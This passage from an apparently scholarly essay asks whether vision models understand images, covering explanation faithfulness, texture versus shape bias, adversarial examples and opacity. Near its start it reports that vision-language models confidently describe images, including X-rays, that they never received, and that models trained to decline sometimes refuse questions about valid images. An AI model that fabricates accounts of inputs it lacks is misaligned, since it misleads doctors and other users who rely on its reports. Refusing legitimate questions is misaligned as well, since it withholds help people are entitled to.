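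Asadi and colleagues saw no noticeable difference between descriptions that models wrote with an image and without one, which is the worst finding for self-explanations. If a doctor's image failed to upload, the doctor could not tell from the text that the model had never received it.

Later tests still found mirages. In *Detect Before You Leap*, Miah, Haque and colleagues (2026) measured rates of 57–75% in 14 models. But training seems able to reduce them. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) describes a method that lowered the rate across ten models from 45–88% to 3–18%. It eliminated mirages for blank images. Most of the remaining mirages involved a wrong image of the right kind, such as another patient's scan. The models also sometimes declined to answer questions about good images.

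### How much the failures prove

Marcus, in *The mirage of visual understanding in current frontier models*, called the mirage study "damning". It is damning evidence against the tests, but much weaker evidence about what a model does when it has the image, just as a student who could pass an exam without opening the textbook may still have read it. Asadi and colleagues say they don't claim that models never use images.

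The paper's own data show that models do use the images. The researchers removed every question that any of three models had answered correctly without the image. In MMMU-Pro, a test of university-level subjects, this left 428 of 1,730 questions. With the images, the three models got 67–73% of these right. Guessing among the four options would give about 25%, so the images must have made most of the difference. On a microscopy test, the same procedure left 240 questions, and the models got only 15–23% right with the images, about what guessing among five options would give. The procedure leaves the hardest questions, so both results understate how well the models do in general. Still, the results show that models can use images well in one field and poorly in another.

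Another reply is that people confabulate too, as the shoppers did when they explained their choice of stockings. This is a fair answer to anyone who demands that models report the causes of their decisions perfectly, but it doesn't cover everything in these studies. The shoppers at least had the stockings in front of them. In the apple study, where people and models did the same task, knowing what an object was affected how well the models followed their rules but had no clear effect on people.

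The most substantial reply comes from Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. They argue that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do in similar cases. In one task, a model reads a patient's profile, predicts whether the patient has heart disease, and explains why. A second model then predicts what the first will answer about a patient who differs in one or two respects, once with the explanation and once without it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

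(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If the explanation raised accuracy from 80% to 85%, for example, the score would be 0.05 / 0.20 = 0.25. The 18 models that Mayne and colleagues tested scored between 0.11 and 0.37, so each model's explanations carried some information overall. A model's own explanations helped more than those of other models, even stronger ones, that had given the same answer. This suggests that models have some access to their own workings that outsiders lack. Between 5% and 15% of the explanations misled every predictor.

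All of those tasks were in text, however, so they show only that a model's words can be a fair guide to how it handles text. The failures with polygons, rackets and missing X-rays concern whether the words are based on the picture, and a similar prediction test with images would be a good way to measure that.

### What a faithful explanation would add

Faithfulness alone isn't enough for understanding, because a faithful explanation can still give a bad reason, such as "because there is a sofa". Even a good reason, such as "because it has whiskers", adds little to the case for understanding if the model would have written it whatever the picture showed.

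Brandom doesn't require reasons to be causes, but someone who gives a reason has to find another or withdraw the claim if the reason turns out to be false. The editing test comes close to checking whether a model does this. A model that reliably passed it with new kinds of pictures would have both abilities that Sellars thought an observer needs, and they would be connected. The argument against the plain classifier, that it only responds and draws no conclusions, wouldn't apply to such a model. An inferentialist could still object that the model takes no responsibility for what it says, and Searle's argument would still apply.

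On the view that understanding is an ability that comes in degrees, a classifier could already have some without words. If it could also explain its decisions faithfully, users could correct it in conversation. If a user pointed out that the "whiskers" were blades of grass, the model would look for other evidence and perhaps change its answer, much as the novice chick sexers improved after reading a page of instructions. Current models can often carry on that conversation, but the tests give little assurance that the picture determines their replies.

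## What classifiers respond to: texture, shape and altered images

A plain classifier doesn't explain its decisions, so researchers study what it responds to by altering pictures and recording how the label changes. Most of these experiments concern shape, because people rely on it heavily. A small child can recognise a cat in a line drawing without fur, colour or background. If a network that does well on photographs can't do this, it probably recognises cats by other features, which may have little to do with cats.

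### A cat with elephant skin

An ordinary photograph of a cat shows both its outline and its fur, so you can't tell from a correct label which of them the network used. Geirhos, Bethge and colleagues separated the two in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2018). They used style transfer, which repaints one picture with the surface patterns of another, to give a cat the cracked grey skin of an elephant. They then tested ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, on the altered image.

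| Picture | ResNet-50's top three labels |
|---|---|
| elephant skin only | Indian elephant 81.4%, indri 10.3%, black swan 8.2% |
| ordinary cat | tabby cat 71.1%, grey fox 17.3%, Siamese cat 3.3% |
| cat with elephant skin | Indian elephant 63.9%, indri 26.4%, black swan 9.6% |

The three probabilities for the mixed picture add up to 99.9%, which leaves almost nothing for any kind of cat. The team made hundreds of these cue-conflict images, including a bear made of aluminium cans and an airplane filled with clock faces. According to Quanta Magazine's *Where We See Shapes, AI Sees Textures* (2019), people identified the images by shape almost every time, while four networks tended to classify them by texture.

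A cat with elephant skin has no correct label, so the networks did not get these pictures wrong. Outline and skin are only evidence of what an animal is. A china ornament can have a perfect cat outline, and someone who saw a patch of cracked grey hide through a gap in a fence would say "elephant" and would probably be right. The test shows which evidence a network relies on when shape and texture disagree, but not whether it can use the other kind.

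### Scrambled silhouettes

In *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape*, also published in 2018, Baker, Lu and colleagues tested whether networks could use shape at all. They used AlexNet and VGG-19, two early convolutional networks. In the first experiment, they filled each of 40 object silhouettes with the texture of another object. VGG-19's top label matched the shape for five images, the texture for four and neither for the other 31, so the result does not show a clear bias towards texture.

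The networks also failed completely with glass figurines and outline drawings, though they recognised some plain black silhouettes. To find out how they recognised the silhouettes, the researchers rearranged them so that the small stretches of edge survived but the overall shape did not. People's accuracy fell to 28%, while the networks gave the same labels as before. When the researchers instead altered the fine detail of the contour and kept the overall shape, people had no difficulty, but the networks could no longer classify the objects correctly.

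Baker and colleagues concluded that these networks respond to local relations between edges but have no access to the shape of the whole object. These later experiments are stronger evidence than the elephant-skinned cat, because texture wasn't competing with shape. Baker and colleagues also warned of a "latency problem", in which a network holds information about shape that its decisions don't reveal because some other cue outweighs it. To show that a network lacks the information, researchers have to remove the other cues, as these experiments did.

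### Two animals from the same sixteen squares

Cue-conflict results usually appear as a single number called shape bias. Researchers leave out the answers that match neither cue and calculate:

shape bias = answers by shape / (answers by shape + answers by texture)

If a network classifies 20 pictures by shape and 60 by texture, its shape bias is 25%. If a change in training then damages its use of texture, so that it still classifies 20 by shape but only 20 by texture, its shape bias doubles to 50%, even though it is no better at recognising shapes.

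*Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (Doshi, Konkle and colleagues, 2025) introduces a test without this flaw. An image generator paints 16 square patches that form one animal in one arrangement and a different animal in another, such as a wolf and an elephant. Both pictures contain the same patches, so a classifier can tell them apart only by the arrangement.

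The Configural Shape Score is the share of pairs for which a network labels both pictures correctly. There are nine categories, so a network that guessed would score 1/9 × 1/9, or about 1.2%. A network that ignored the arrangement would give both pictures the same label and score zero.

Doshi and colleagues tested 86 models, whose sensitivity to arrangement ranged from almost none to nearly the human level. The most sensitive were vision transformers trained either on unlabeled images, as the DINOv2 models were, or on images paired with text, as SigLIP and EVA-CLIP were. A model's accuracy on ImageNet predicted its sensitivity poorly.

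| Model | What it learned from | ImageNet accuracy | Configural Shape Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | labelled images | 76.35% | 23.61% |
| SigLIP ViT-B/16 | images with text | 74.96% | 77.78% |
| DINOv2-B/14 | images alone | 84.1% | 61.11% |

Even the network with the lowest of these scores has some sensitivity to shape. If its successes on the two pictures of a pair were independent, it would need to get about 49% of single pictures right to score 24%.

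The researchers also looked for the source of this ability in DINOv2, which cuts an image into a grid of 16 by 16 patches. When they let each patch use information only from neighbours one or two patches away, the score dropped sharply, especially when they did this in the middle layers. When each patch could use information only from more distant patches, the score hardly changed. So the network needs to relate parts of the image that lie far apart. BagNets, which can combine information only within small areas, scored about as well as guessing, which rules out odd-looking joins between the squares as the source of the answer.

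These results show that Baker and colleagues' conclusion does not hold for networks in general. AlexNet and VGG-19 may well have no access to overall shape, but some later networks clearly do.

### Why the recent studies disagree

Two studies from 2026 seem to contradict this. Mugihiko Kato, Biyu He and colleagues compared people with more than 200 networks on 240 images from 48 everyday categories. Some images were black silhouettes, some were textures such as fur with no visible outline, and others were filled with small copies of an object, which kept its inner detail but destroyed the usual silhouette. Südostschweiz's *KI hat gravierende Schwächen beim Erkennen von Formen* (2026), a news report on the study, says that no network reproduced the human pattern across all these conditions. When only the silhouette could identify the object, the networks consistently did worse than people.

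*Contour integration in humans and CNNs* (Herzog, Lonnqvist and colleagues, 2026) tested 50 people and 1,038 networks on fragmented contours of objects such as bananas and shovels. There were 12 categories to choose from, so guessing would be right about 8% of the time. People got roughly 20% to 80% right, depending on how much of the contour was shown. Most networks did only slightly better than chance at every level of fragmentation, and all did far worse than people. Some networks struggled even with complete contours. Both people and networks named the objects perfectly in the original colour photographs.

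The conflict is mostly about the word "shape", which covers several abilities that a network can have separately.

| Test | What the viewer has to use | Best networks compared with people |
|---|---|---|
| Anagrams (Doshi and colleagues) | the arrangement of painted parts | close |
| Silhouettes (Kato, He and colleagues) | the outline alone | behind |
| Fragments (Herzog and colleagues) | an outline joined up from pieces | far behind |

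The painted elephant has inner detail as well as an outline, and a network can relate its parts to each other. A silhouette has no inner parts, and in a fragmented drawing the viewer has to put together even the outline. A network could be good at the first task and bad at the other two, so a high Configural Shape Score doesn't show that a network has human-like shape vision in general. Herzog and colleagues conclude that if networks can name everything in the photographs without being able to join up contours, then recognition doesn't require that ability, and people may depend on contours less than cartoons and cave paintings suggest.

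Shape also includes depth. Cutler, Baumel and colleagues (2026), in *Three-dimensional shape cues affect human and artificial recognition systems differently*, made 120,000 pictures of objects with the wrong textures, seen from many angles, with and without shading. Without shading, five leading networks identified the shape in 35% of trials and the texture in 27%, while people identified the shape in 87% and the texture in 56%. By the formula above, the networks had a shape bias of 56%, even though they recognized shape poorly. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the researchers told people which cue to use but took the networks' answers from their probabilities. But the networks named either the shape or the texture in only 61% of trials, below the 87% that people reached for shape alone, so the instructions can't explain the whole gap.

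Shading narrowed the gap, but it seemed to help people and networks differently. It helped people mainly with unusual viewpoints, where they would need to work out the object's form, and it helped networks most with the usual ones. Cutler and colleagues infer that networks treat shading as one more surface pattern. This inference is plausible but indirect, and it may not hold for networks trained differently. The networks in *Human-level 3D shape perception emerges from multi-view learning* (bonnen, Malik and Kanazawa, 2026) learned from sequences of views and information about the camera's movement, and they matched human accuracy in experiments on three-dimensional shape.

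### Is convolution to blame?

*CNNs Don't See Shape* (Kayyam, 2026) offers the boldest explanation of texture bias, that it is built into purely feed-forward convolutional networks, in which signals pass only from earlier layers to later ones. The paper argues that small detectors respond most to fine local patterns, and that pooling, which makes a network tolerant of small shifts, discards the exact positions that define a shape. On this view, more data won't remove the bias, and engineers need new designs, such as networks with feedback from later layers to earlier ones.

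Kayyam attributes much of the disagreement among earlier studies to the images they used. Geirhos and colleagues' method spread the texture over the background as well as the object, and studies that try to remove one cue at a time always leave traces of that cue. Kayyam therefore trained small networks from scratch on 5,000 tiny images in which every square was striped and every circle was dotted, so either cue was enough to give the right answer. When the test images swapped the textures, the networks classified them by texture. They also did better with texture alone than with shape alone.

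This is clear evidence of a preference for texture, but weaker evidence that the networks couldn't learn shapes, because nothing in the training gave them a reason to. It also doesn't show that convolution caused the preference, since the comparison networks, including one without convolution, relied more on texture too. The striped squares may just have been easier to learn by texture.

Doshi and colleagues' results support one part of Kayyam's case and count against another. Engineers have tried to reduce texture bias by training networks on images with scrambled textures or on deliberately misleading images, and by keeping only the most active units in each layer. All of these methods raised the networks' shape bias but did little or nothing for their Configural Shape Score. Kayyam makes a similar criticism of fixes that change a network's behaviour without changing its mechanism. Kayyam's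 own attempt, a convolutional network that keeps most of its units inactive, relied more on shape with the squares and circles but showed no improvement on textured digits and clothes.

Training clearly matters for transformers, however. The two ViT-B/16 models in the table above have the same basic design and almost the same ImageNet accuracy, yet one scored 24% and the other 78%. Kayyam regards transformers as only a partial remedy because they can remain insensitive to shuffling an image's patches. That description fits the model that scored 24% much better than the one that scored 78%.

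There is less evidence about whether better training could do the same for convolutional networks. Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2026), in *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, report that training modelled on human visual development produces networks that rely on shape. The Kempner Institute's *AI Vision Models Can Mimic a Key Step* describes models without feedback connections that, after further training on contours, handled a wide range of curves and did best with the kinds of contour that people find easiest. This makes it doubtful that joining up contours requires feedback. Kayyam's "cannot" is stronger than the evidence supports, although it does seem to fit convolutional networks trained in the usual way.

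### Changes that nobody can see

An adversarial example is an image altered so slightly that people don't notice, but a network labels it wrongly. For example, a network might label a photograph that still looks like a cat as "teapot" with high confidence. Szegedy and others found that the same alterations could mislead several different networks, which Baker and colleagues cite as a sign that the networks weren't using overall shape, since the alterations didn't change it.

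Such a small change can have a large effect because many tiny effects can add up. For images close to the cat photograph described at the start, a ReLU network's cat score is a weighted sum of the image's 1,440,000 numbers. Suppose the multipliers average only 0.00001 in size. If camera noise moves every number up or down by 1 at random, the effects mostly cancel and the score typically changes by about 0.01. But if every change pushes the score down, it falls by 14.4, far more than the 2 points by which "cat" led "dog" in the earlier example. Random noise practically never lines up like this, so ordinary tests can miss the problem.

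*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas et al., 2019) argued that adversarial examples arise because networks use patterns that do help to classify images. For several years most researchers had instead considered them a defect, caused by networks responding to meaningless quirks. Ilyas and colleagues invisibly altered training photographs so that an existing network misclassified each one, then relabelled each photograph with the network's wrong answer. To a person, the new labels looked wrong. A second network trained only on these photographs still did far better than chance on ordinary photographs with correct labels.

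The second network can't have learned about cats from the visible animals, because the labels didn't match them. It must have learned from the invisible patterns, and those patterns must also occur in normal photographs of cats, or they would have been useless in the test. So adversarial changes exploit, at least in part, real regularities that people can't see. This is close to Boge's worry that a network may rely on a feature for which nobody has a concept.

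The experiment shows that the patterns are "real" in the limited sense that they predict the labels of new photographs from the same collection. It doesn't establish whether they are features of the cats themselves. They might lie in the fine structure of fur, or they might come from the way people photograph cats and store the pictures, in which case they would be invisible shortcuts.

### Performance and competence

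Linguists distinguish between what speakers know about a language and what they manage to say when, for example, they are tired or interrupted. The psychologist Chaz Firestone applied this distinction to machines in *Performance vs. Competence in Human–Machine Comparisons* (2020). A network and a person may respond differently to the same picture because one of them lacks an ability, or because something about the test hides an ability that one of them has. Firestone advises making the conditions comparable before drawing conclusions, as psychologists try to do when they compare people with animals.

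With adversarial examples, for instance, human eyes can't register a change of 1 in 255 at a single pixel, so people ignore it without effort or insight. Their answers might be less stable if they could see it. Firestone and Zhenglong Zhou also gave people the network's task. They showed them images that look meaningless but that networks confidently label as particular objects, and asked which label a machine would choose. People picked the network's label more often than chance would predict, which suggests that human and machine vision have more in common than these images make it seem.

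The same caution applies to drawings and silhouettes. Children grow up with picture books, whereas a network trained on ImageNet has learned mainly from photographs, so a failure with black silhouettes may partly reflect unfamiliar material. But unfamiliarity doesn't explain every failure. In Baker and colleagues' scrambling experiment, the networks labelled some intact silhouettes correctly, so the material wasn't too unfamiliar for them, yet they kept giving the same labels after scrambling had destroyed the shape.

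The test in *Can Machines Really See Objects in Images?* (Peng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) needs the caution more. The paper compares ordinary classifiers to a thermometer, which can show whether a sealed box contains water or ice without anyone looking inside. No outside measurement can show whether a coin in the box is heads or tails. The visual version of the coin is a square outline in random black and white noise, either complete or with a single pixel flipped. Convolutional networks and transformers could tell the two apart in small images, but their accuracy collapsed to 50% beyond a certain image size. Larger networks and more training data only raised the size at which this happened.

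Peng and colleagues explain this by "syntactic distance", which is zero when the same operation turns either picture into the other. Flipping a pixel breaks the square, and flipping it again repairs it. They argue that the distance between cats and dogs is not zero, because one has to add stripes in one direction and remove them in the other. But flipping the pixels where two black and white pictures differ turns either one into the other. By that standard a black and white cat and dog are at zero distance too, so the measure doesn't pick out tasks that require a grasp of the whole. The collapse is a real limit on the networks. Whether it separates them from people is less clear, because a person looking for one wrong pixel in a field of noise would probably have to trace the outline bit by bit.

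### Which differences count against understanding

If understanding why an image shows a cat means connecting the label to features that justify it, the strongest evidence against understanding is a network that keeps the label when those features are gone, or drops it when they are still present. Scrambled silhouettes are an example of the first failure. AlexNet and VGG-19 had learned something about the pieces of a bear but very little about how they fit together. The same criticism applies somewhat less to the ImageNet-trained transformer that scored 24% on the anagrams, and much less to SigLIP.

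Adversarial examples are cases of the latter, even though Ilyas and colleagues' finding means that the network is responding to something real. The ears, whiskers and outline are all still in the picture, and if the network had connected "cat" firmly to those features, a pattern too faint to see wouldn't outweigh them. This fits Freeborn's idea of fractured understanding well.

Failures with silhouettes and broken contours show that a network recognizes objects in a narrower range of images than a person does. If understanding comes in degrees, this narrower range means the network has less of it. The network may still understand something of the photographs it does recognize, just as someone who can't read maps may still know the city.

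The preference for texture in cue-conflict images is the weakest evidence that classifiers don't understand what they see. It is a fault only if the network can't use shape when texture is missing or misleading, and the shape bias figure doesn't measure that. Shape doesn't fully determine what a thing is, either. The Max Planck Institute for Human Cognitive and Brain Sciences' *Does AI perceive and make sense of the world* describes a study in which people organised objects mainly by what they knew about them, such as being related to animals or to fire. The networks relied more on visual properties, which the researchers took to include shape as well as colour. An inferentialist would say that even a network that recognised shapes perfectly was only labelling.

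Some networks now differ from people because they have become more accurate. *Can deep neural networks learn biological vision?* (Linsley, Feng and Serre, 2025) reports that as networks' accuracy on ImageNet rose to about 70%, they got better at predicting the activity of neurons in monkeys' visual cortex, but beyond that point they got worse. EVA-02, which outperformed people on a corrected version of ImageNet, predicted the neurons no better than a small network from 2019. The researchers also asked people to mark the parts of photographs that mattered for recognition, and compared these with the parts that most affected the networks. Agreement was highest for a network of middling accuracy and dropped steeply for more accurate ones.

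That need not be a loss of understanding, since a network could recognise cats well without doing it the way primates do. Linsley and colleagues think the unfamiliar strategies could be valuable for analysing medical images. But the features they list for the most accurate networks include background textures and even labels in the picture, and a network that depends on those has learned more about the photographs than about the animals in them.

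## Opacity, and what does and does not follow from it

Researchers who scramble silhouettes or repaint cats learn about a classifier from the labels it returns, without looking inside it. The network's internals can be inspected, but people still can't explain its decisions. This opacity alone doesn't imply that the network understands nothing, that we could never tell if it did, that nobody should rely on it, or that it can't teach us anything about the world, though some people draw these conclusions.

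### A complete record that explains nothing

Suppose a classifier labels a photograph of a white cat in the snow "Arctic fox". An engineer who wanted to know why could print out the whole calculation. For ResNet-50, a fairly small network by current standards, it would contain roughly four billion multiplications, using about 25 million weights. A typical line would show the network multiplying 1.73 by −0.04 and adding the result to a running total, and no line would be labeled "snow" or "ears".

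Duede (2022), in *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery*, grants that such a network is fully transparent as mathematics. But nobody can interpret its parts in terms of the things the network is about. The −0.04 in the printout can't be interpreted like a number in a simple formula for house prices, where the number that multiplies the floor area is the price of an extra square metre.

This kind of opacity affects even a system's developers, who know how each unit works, how the units connect and how the training went, but still don't know why the system does what it does. Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, points out that a company may hide its code, and that many users couldn't read the code if they had it. Publishing it would end the secrecy, and a good course would help the users, but neither would solve this problem for the developers.

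### What people would have to know

The philosopher Paul Humphreys introduced the term "epistemic opacity" in a 2004 book that discussed computer simulations. A process is epistemically opaque if people can't know all the factors that bear on whether to believe its results. Simulations are usually opaque because they have too many steps for a person to check. An engineer could check any one of the multiplications ResNet-50 uses to classify the white cat, but checking them all at one per second, without sleeping, would take her about 127 years.

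Length can't be the only thing that makes a computation opaque. Nobody could personally check every addition in a national census, yet it's easy to explain how the total came about. *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* (2022), by the philosopher Kathleen Creel, distinguishes three things people might know about a system: the algorithm it follows, how the code carries out that algorithm, and how the program ran on particular hardware and data. We know the census algorithm, which is to count everyone once, but not the rule a classifier uses to tell cats from foxes, because no one wrote it.

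Florian Boge, whose stand-ins for concepts came up earlier, distinguishes opacity about how a network learned from opacity about what it learned. Anders Søgaard, who works in computer science and philosophy, made a similar distinction in 2023. He calls a network inference-opaque if experts can't say, on inspection, why in general its inputs lead to its outputs, and training-opaque if they can't say how its weights came from its training data. A doctor can justify a diagnosis in two corresponding ways, by pointing to a patch on the X-ray that looks like a tumour or by saying that past patients with the same symptoms had cancer.

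Applied to the white cat, these accounts ask for different pieces of knowledge:

| Kind of opacity | What people would have to know to remove it |
|---|---|
| Humphreys | everything in the calculation that bears on whether to believe "Arctic fox" |
| Creel: algorithm | the general rule by which the network separates foxes from cats |
| Creel: structure | how the weights carry out that rule |
| Creel: run | what happened to this file on this computer, such as whether the program cropped out the cat's face |
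| Boge: how | how training changed the network in response to the photographs |
| Boge: what | what the network learned to treat as a sign of an Arctic fox, perhaps snow |
| Søgaard: inference | why the finished weights turn pictures like this one into "Arctic fox" |
| Søgaard: training | which photographs pushed the weights to their present values, and how |

People can have some of this knowledge without the rest. If the program did crop out the cat's face, that may explain the mistake, even though nobody knows the network's general rule. If every Arctic fox in the training set stood in snow, the engineers can make a good guess about the cause of the mistake. But the network might have relied on the white fur instead of the snow, so they would still have to find out what it learned.

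### Where the opacity comes from

Søgaard also asks which properties of networks make them opaque. To test a property, he adds it to a model that everyone finds easy to follow, such as a short chain of if-then rules, and sees whether people can still follow it.

| Property | Enough to make inference opaque? | Enough to make training opaque? |
|---|---|---|
| size: very many weights | yes | no |
| continuity: values that vary smoothly | no | no |
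| nonlinearity: steps such as ReLU | no | no |
| instrumentality: units with no meaning assigned in advance | no | no |
| incrementality: learning from small batches in a particular order | no | yes, unless the order provably makes no difference |

A little nonlinearity is easy to follow, though many writers blame nonlinearity for opacity. Søgaard gives an example with two steps. The first replaces x with 3x + 4 if x is above 30, and otherwise leaves it alone. The second multiplies the result by 4 and adds 3 if the result is above 15, and otherwise leaves it alone. An input of 10 stays at 10, 20 becomes 83, and 40 becomes 124 and then 499. With a little work, anyone can see that the two steps together give x for inputs up to 15, 4x + 3 from there to 30, and 12x + 19 above that. Thousands of such steps would be too hard to follow because there are so many of them.

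A large model's training isn't necessarily opaque, because the model may consist of simple statistics. If each number in a spam filter records how often a word appears in spam, anyone can recount it, however many words there are. But training may adjust a network's only two weights millions of times in an order that nobody recorded. Opacity in training and opacity in decisions are independent in principle. A computer that picked weights at random could, by extraordinary luck, produce an exact copy of a trained image classifier without using any photographs. The copy's decisions would be as hard to explain as the original's, even though it had no training.

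Søgaard is probably right that no small model is inference-opaque, but size alone doesn't seem to be enough to make a model opaque. The one-layer classifier has over a million weights per label, yet people can take in its blurred template at a glance. We struggle when a model has many weights and we can't recognise a pattern in them. Researchers might therefore make a network less opaque by finding patterns in it, without making it smaller. Any summary they produce will still leave something out. Søgaard compares this to summarising *The Lord of the Rings* on one page and then on half a page.

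### "We can't explain it, so it doesn't understand"

This argument needs another premise:

1. People cannot explain the classifier's decisions.
2. If people cannot explain a system's decisions, the system does not understand anything.
3. So the classifier does not understand anything.

People rarely state the second premise, and it is hard to believe once stated. Greif, in *Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency*, notes that "opacity" can refer either to a property of an AI system or to the situation of the people trying to know about it. The first premise is about the people. Suppose a research team publishes a full explanation of the classifier. The classifier is then no longer opaque, but none of its weights have changed. If understanding depends on what the network does and how, publishing the explanation doesn't change how much the network understands.

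The premise also fails for people. Nobody can explain, neuron by neuron, how a zoologist recognises a lynx, but we don't conclude that zoologists don't understand lynxes. We can explain exactly why a thermostat switches on the heating, but that doesn't mean it understands anything.

Those who find the argument convincing may actually mean that the classifier can't give reasons, which is Brandom's objection and has nothing to do with opacity. Or they may suspect that there is no tidy explanation to find, because the network is a patchwork of local tricks of the kind Freeborn describes. That would count against its understanding. But failing to find an explanation is good evidence that none exists only if the search was thorough, and the more there is to search, the longer that takes.

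### "We can't explain it, so we can't tell whether it understands"

This is more plausible, because some accounts of understanding depend on what is inside the system. Freeborn requires the system to have a part that works as an adequate model of its target, and Tamir and Shech look for well-structured representations. Duede argues in *The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models* (2023) that because networks are opaque, no one can directly check how much they represent.

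Duede places scientific models on a scale from fine-grained, where nearly every part stands for something, to highly idealised, where few parts do. A scale model of a bridge with all its components in the right positions is fine-grained. At the idealised end, physicists have modelled flowing liquids as points that move in discrete steps on a flat grid. This model gets the large-scale flow roughly right, but the grid would badly mislead anyone who studied it to learn what water consists of. A classifier's inputs stand for the colours in a photograph and its outputs for kinds of thing, but we don't know whether its hidden layers also represent features of the world, such as ears.

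Duede uses Creel's distinctions to explain why inspecting a network can't settle whether its units represent anything. Without knowing what rule the network follows, we can't see whether its units correspond to anything in the world. We also don't know how the weights carry out that rule, so we can't see how any particular unit would do so. The units may still represent something, but the case for that has to rest on indirect evidence, and Duede finds the usual evidence weak.

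A standard convolutional classifier sends no information back to earlier layers, whereas the visual cortex sends back about ten times as much as it sends forward. This weakens the common argument that the network's layers are like those of the cortex, whose cells detect edges and then combinations of edges. Another argument is that the network must be building complex concepts from simple ones because each layer builds on the one before. Duede replies that a layer could represent the previous layer without representing the world. Similarly, a photograph of a painting of an orchard is a photograph of the painting rather than the orchard, even though it preserves much of what is in the painting.

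Some researchers say that networks spread each concept over many units and use each unit for many concepts. Duede thinks this makes the problem worse, because changing one weight or repeating the training would then alter what every unit contributes, so there is no reason to expect any unit to have a definite meaning. On this view, we can justifiably say at most that networks are highly idealised models.

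The argument about retraining proves less than Duede suggests. If one training run puts an ear detector in one unit and the next run puts it in another, both networks still detect ears, just as English and French speakers can both talk about cats using different words. Duede accepts that brains hold detailed representations spread over many neurons, and says we know this because people can tell us what they represent. Vision-language models can also describe what they see, but they have described X-rays they were not given, so their descriptions alone are weak evidence of what they represent.

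Duede is right that calling a unit an "ear detector" because it responds to a few ears assumes what the researcher has to show. But scrambled silhouettes provided good evidence that AlexNet and VGG-19 ignore overall shape, without anyone having to read the weights. Researchers can also switch units off and see what changes, as Bau and colleagues did when they removed trees from generated pictures. Such experiments can mislead, but so can the tests we give to parrots and people. Opacity therefore prevents us from reading off the weights whether a classifier understands what it sees, but we can still investigate this with the slower methods we already use with other minds.

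### "We can't explain it, so we shouldn't rely on it"

People rely on many things they can't explain. Most people who use a microscope, for example, couldn't explain its optics. Juan Durán and Nico Formanek turned this observation into a theory called computational reliabilism. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (Doboszewski and Elder, 2026) describes it as the view that researchers are justified in believing an algorithm's results if the algorithm gives trustworthy results most of the time, whether or not they understand its inner workings.

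The philosopher Alex John London points out that doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it relieved pain, because they had good evidence that it did. By the same reasoning, a skin cancer classifier most needs careful trials.

The weakness of this view is that a track record covers only conditions like those it came from. Suppose our classifier mislabels half of all cats in snow and gets every other cat right. If 100 of the 10,000 cats in the test photographs are in snow, it scores 99.5%. At a Norwegian animal shelter in January, where 60% of the photographs show cats in snow, it would score 70%. Trials of medicines have the same limit. Aspirin's long record with adults didn't reveal its link to a rare and dangerous illness in children.

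The best practical reason for wanting an explanation is that the shelter could have learned of the problem in advance from one that mentioned snow. But there are other precautions. Doboszewski and Elder propose conditions for astronomers who want to use networks to turn patchy telescope data into images of black holes. The training data should cover a wide range of physical possibilities, and researchers should track any bias their own choices introduce. They should also test the method in a domain they have already explored by other means. Beyond that domain, they should trust its results only if independent methods agree.

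Doboszewski and Elder describe a network that learned to estimate the density of matter in a simulated universe to within about 10% from a single galaxy. It failed when researchers gave it galaxies from a different set of simulations, and because the network was opaque, they couldn't easily tell why. Testing it on the other simulations was still enough to reveal the problem. The shelter could likewise have a person check a sample of winter photographs before relying on the classifier.

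The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin thinks that people should often avoid opaque models when the stakes are high. A common way to explain such a model is to build a simpler one that imitates it, but the imitation shows only how the original might work. Rudin prefers models that people can follow from the start, such as short lists of rules, and argues that these are often just as accurate. Fleisher defends the imitations because scientists learn a great deal from models that simplify and distort. He also reports that many developers find deep networks significantly more accurate at visual recognition. That seems right, given how little progress programmers made in writing rules for recognising kittens. Rudin's advice is easier to follow for a decision based on a table of facts, such as whether to grant someone bail, than for one based on photographs.

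When a decision affects someone's life, accuracy may not be enough. Fleisher notes that opacity makes it harder for people to contest a decision or to get a better result next time. A man whom a face recognition system has wrongly matched to a suspect needs a reason he can dispute, and the system's excellent record with other faces doesn't give him one. This concern doesn't arise when astronomers use an opaque system to study black holes, because no person is the subject of the decision.

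Some philosophers suspect a double standard, and John Zerilli and colleagues argue that people often demand more transparency from algorithms than from human decision-makers, whose thinking is also largely hidden. Søgaard imagines a doctor, Mary, whose sleep apnoea patients have all happened to have bushy eyebrows. Eric also has bushy eyebrows, and when Mary diagnoses him with sleep apnoea, he suspects that they influenced her. Mary may not know whether they did, and nobody can look inside her head to check. If Mary were a network, investigators could print out every step of the computation, or edit the eyebrows out of a photograph and run the network on it again.

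This is a good reply to anyone who wants a complete account of how a machine works but asks for nothing similar from doctors. It doesn't show that the standards should always be the same. Mary can give medical grounds for her diagnosis, and Eric can take those to another doctor, even if they weren't the whole cause of her decision. Networks are also much easier to test than brains, so it may be reasonable to expect more of them.

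### "We can't explain it, so it teaches us nothing about the world"

A network could be perfectly reliable without improving our understanding of the things it classifies. Sullivan (2022), in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, argues that opacity is not the main reason when this happens. One of her examples is a model of segregation that the economist Thomas Schelling first tried out with coins on a checkerboard. The two types of coin stand for people of different races, and a coin moves if fewer than 30% of its neighbours are of its own type. The board ends up segregated, even though no coin needs most of its neighbours to be of its own type.

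The model shows how mild preferences could segregate a city, and it makes no difference whether a person or a computer moves the coins. But to learn why actual cities are segregated, we need evidence that such preferences really influence where people move. Sullivan calls a lack of such evidence "link uncertainty". She then compares three deep networks that she considers equally opaque:

| Network | What it uses | Evidence linking it to the world |
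|---|---|---|
| melanoma classifier | photographs of skin | strong, since doctors already judge moles largely by their appearance |
| Deep Patient, which predicts diseases | medical records | mixed, since it may partly track doctors' earlier decisions to order tests |
| sexual orientation classifier | photographs from dating websites | very weak, since it may track grooming and the way people pose |

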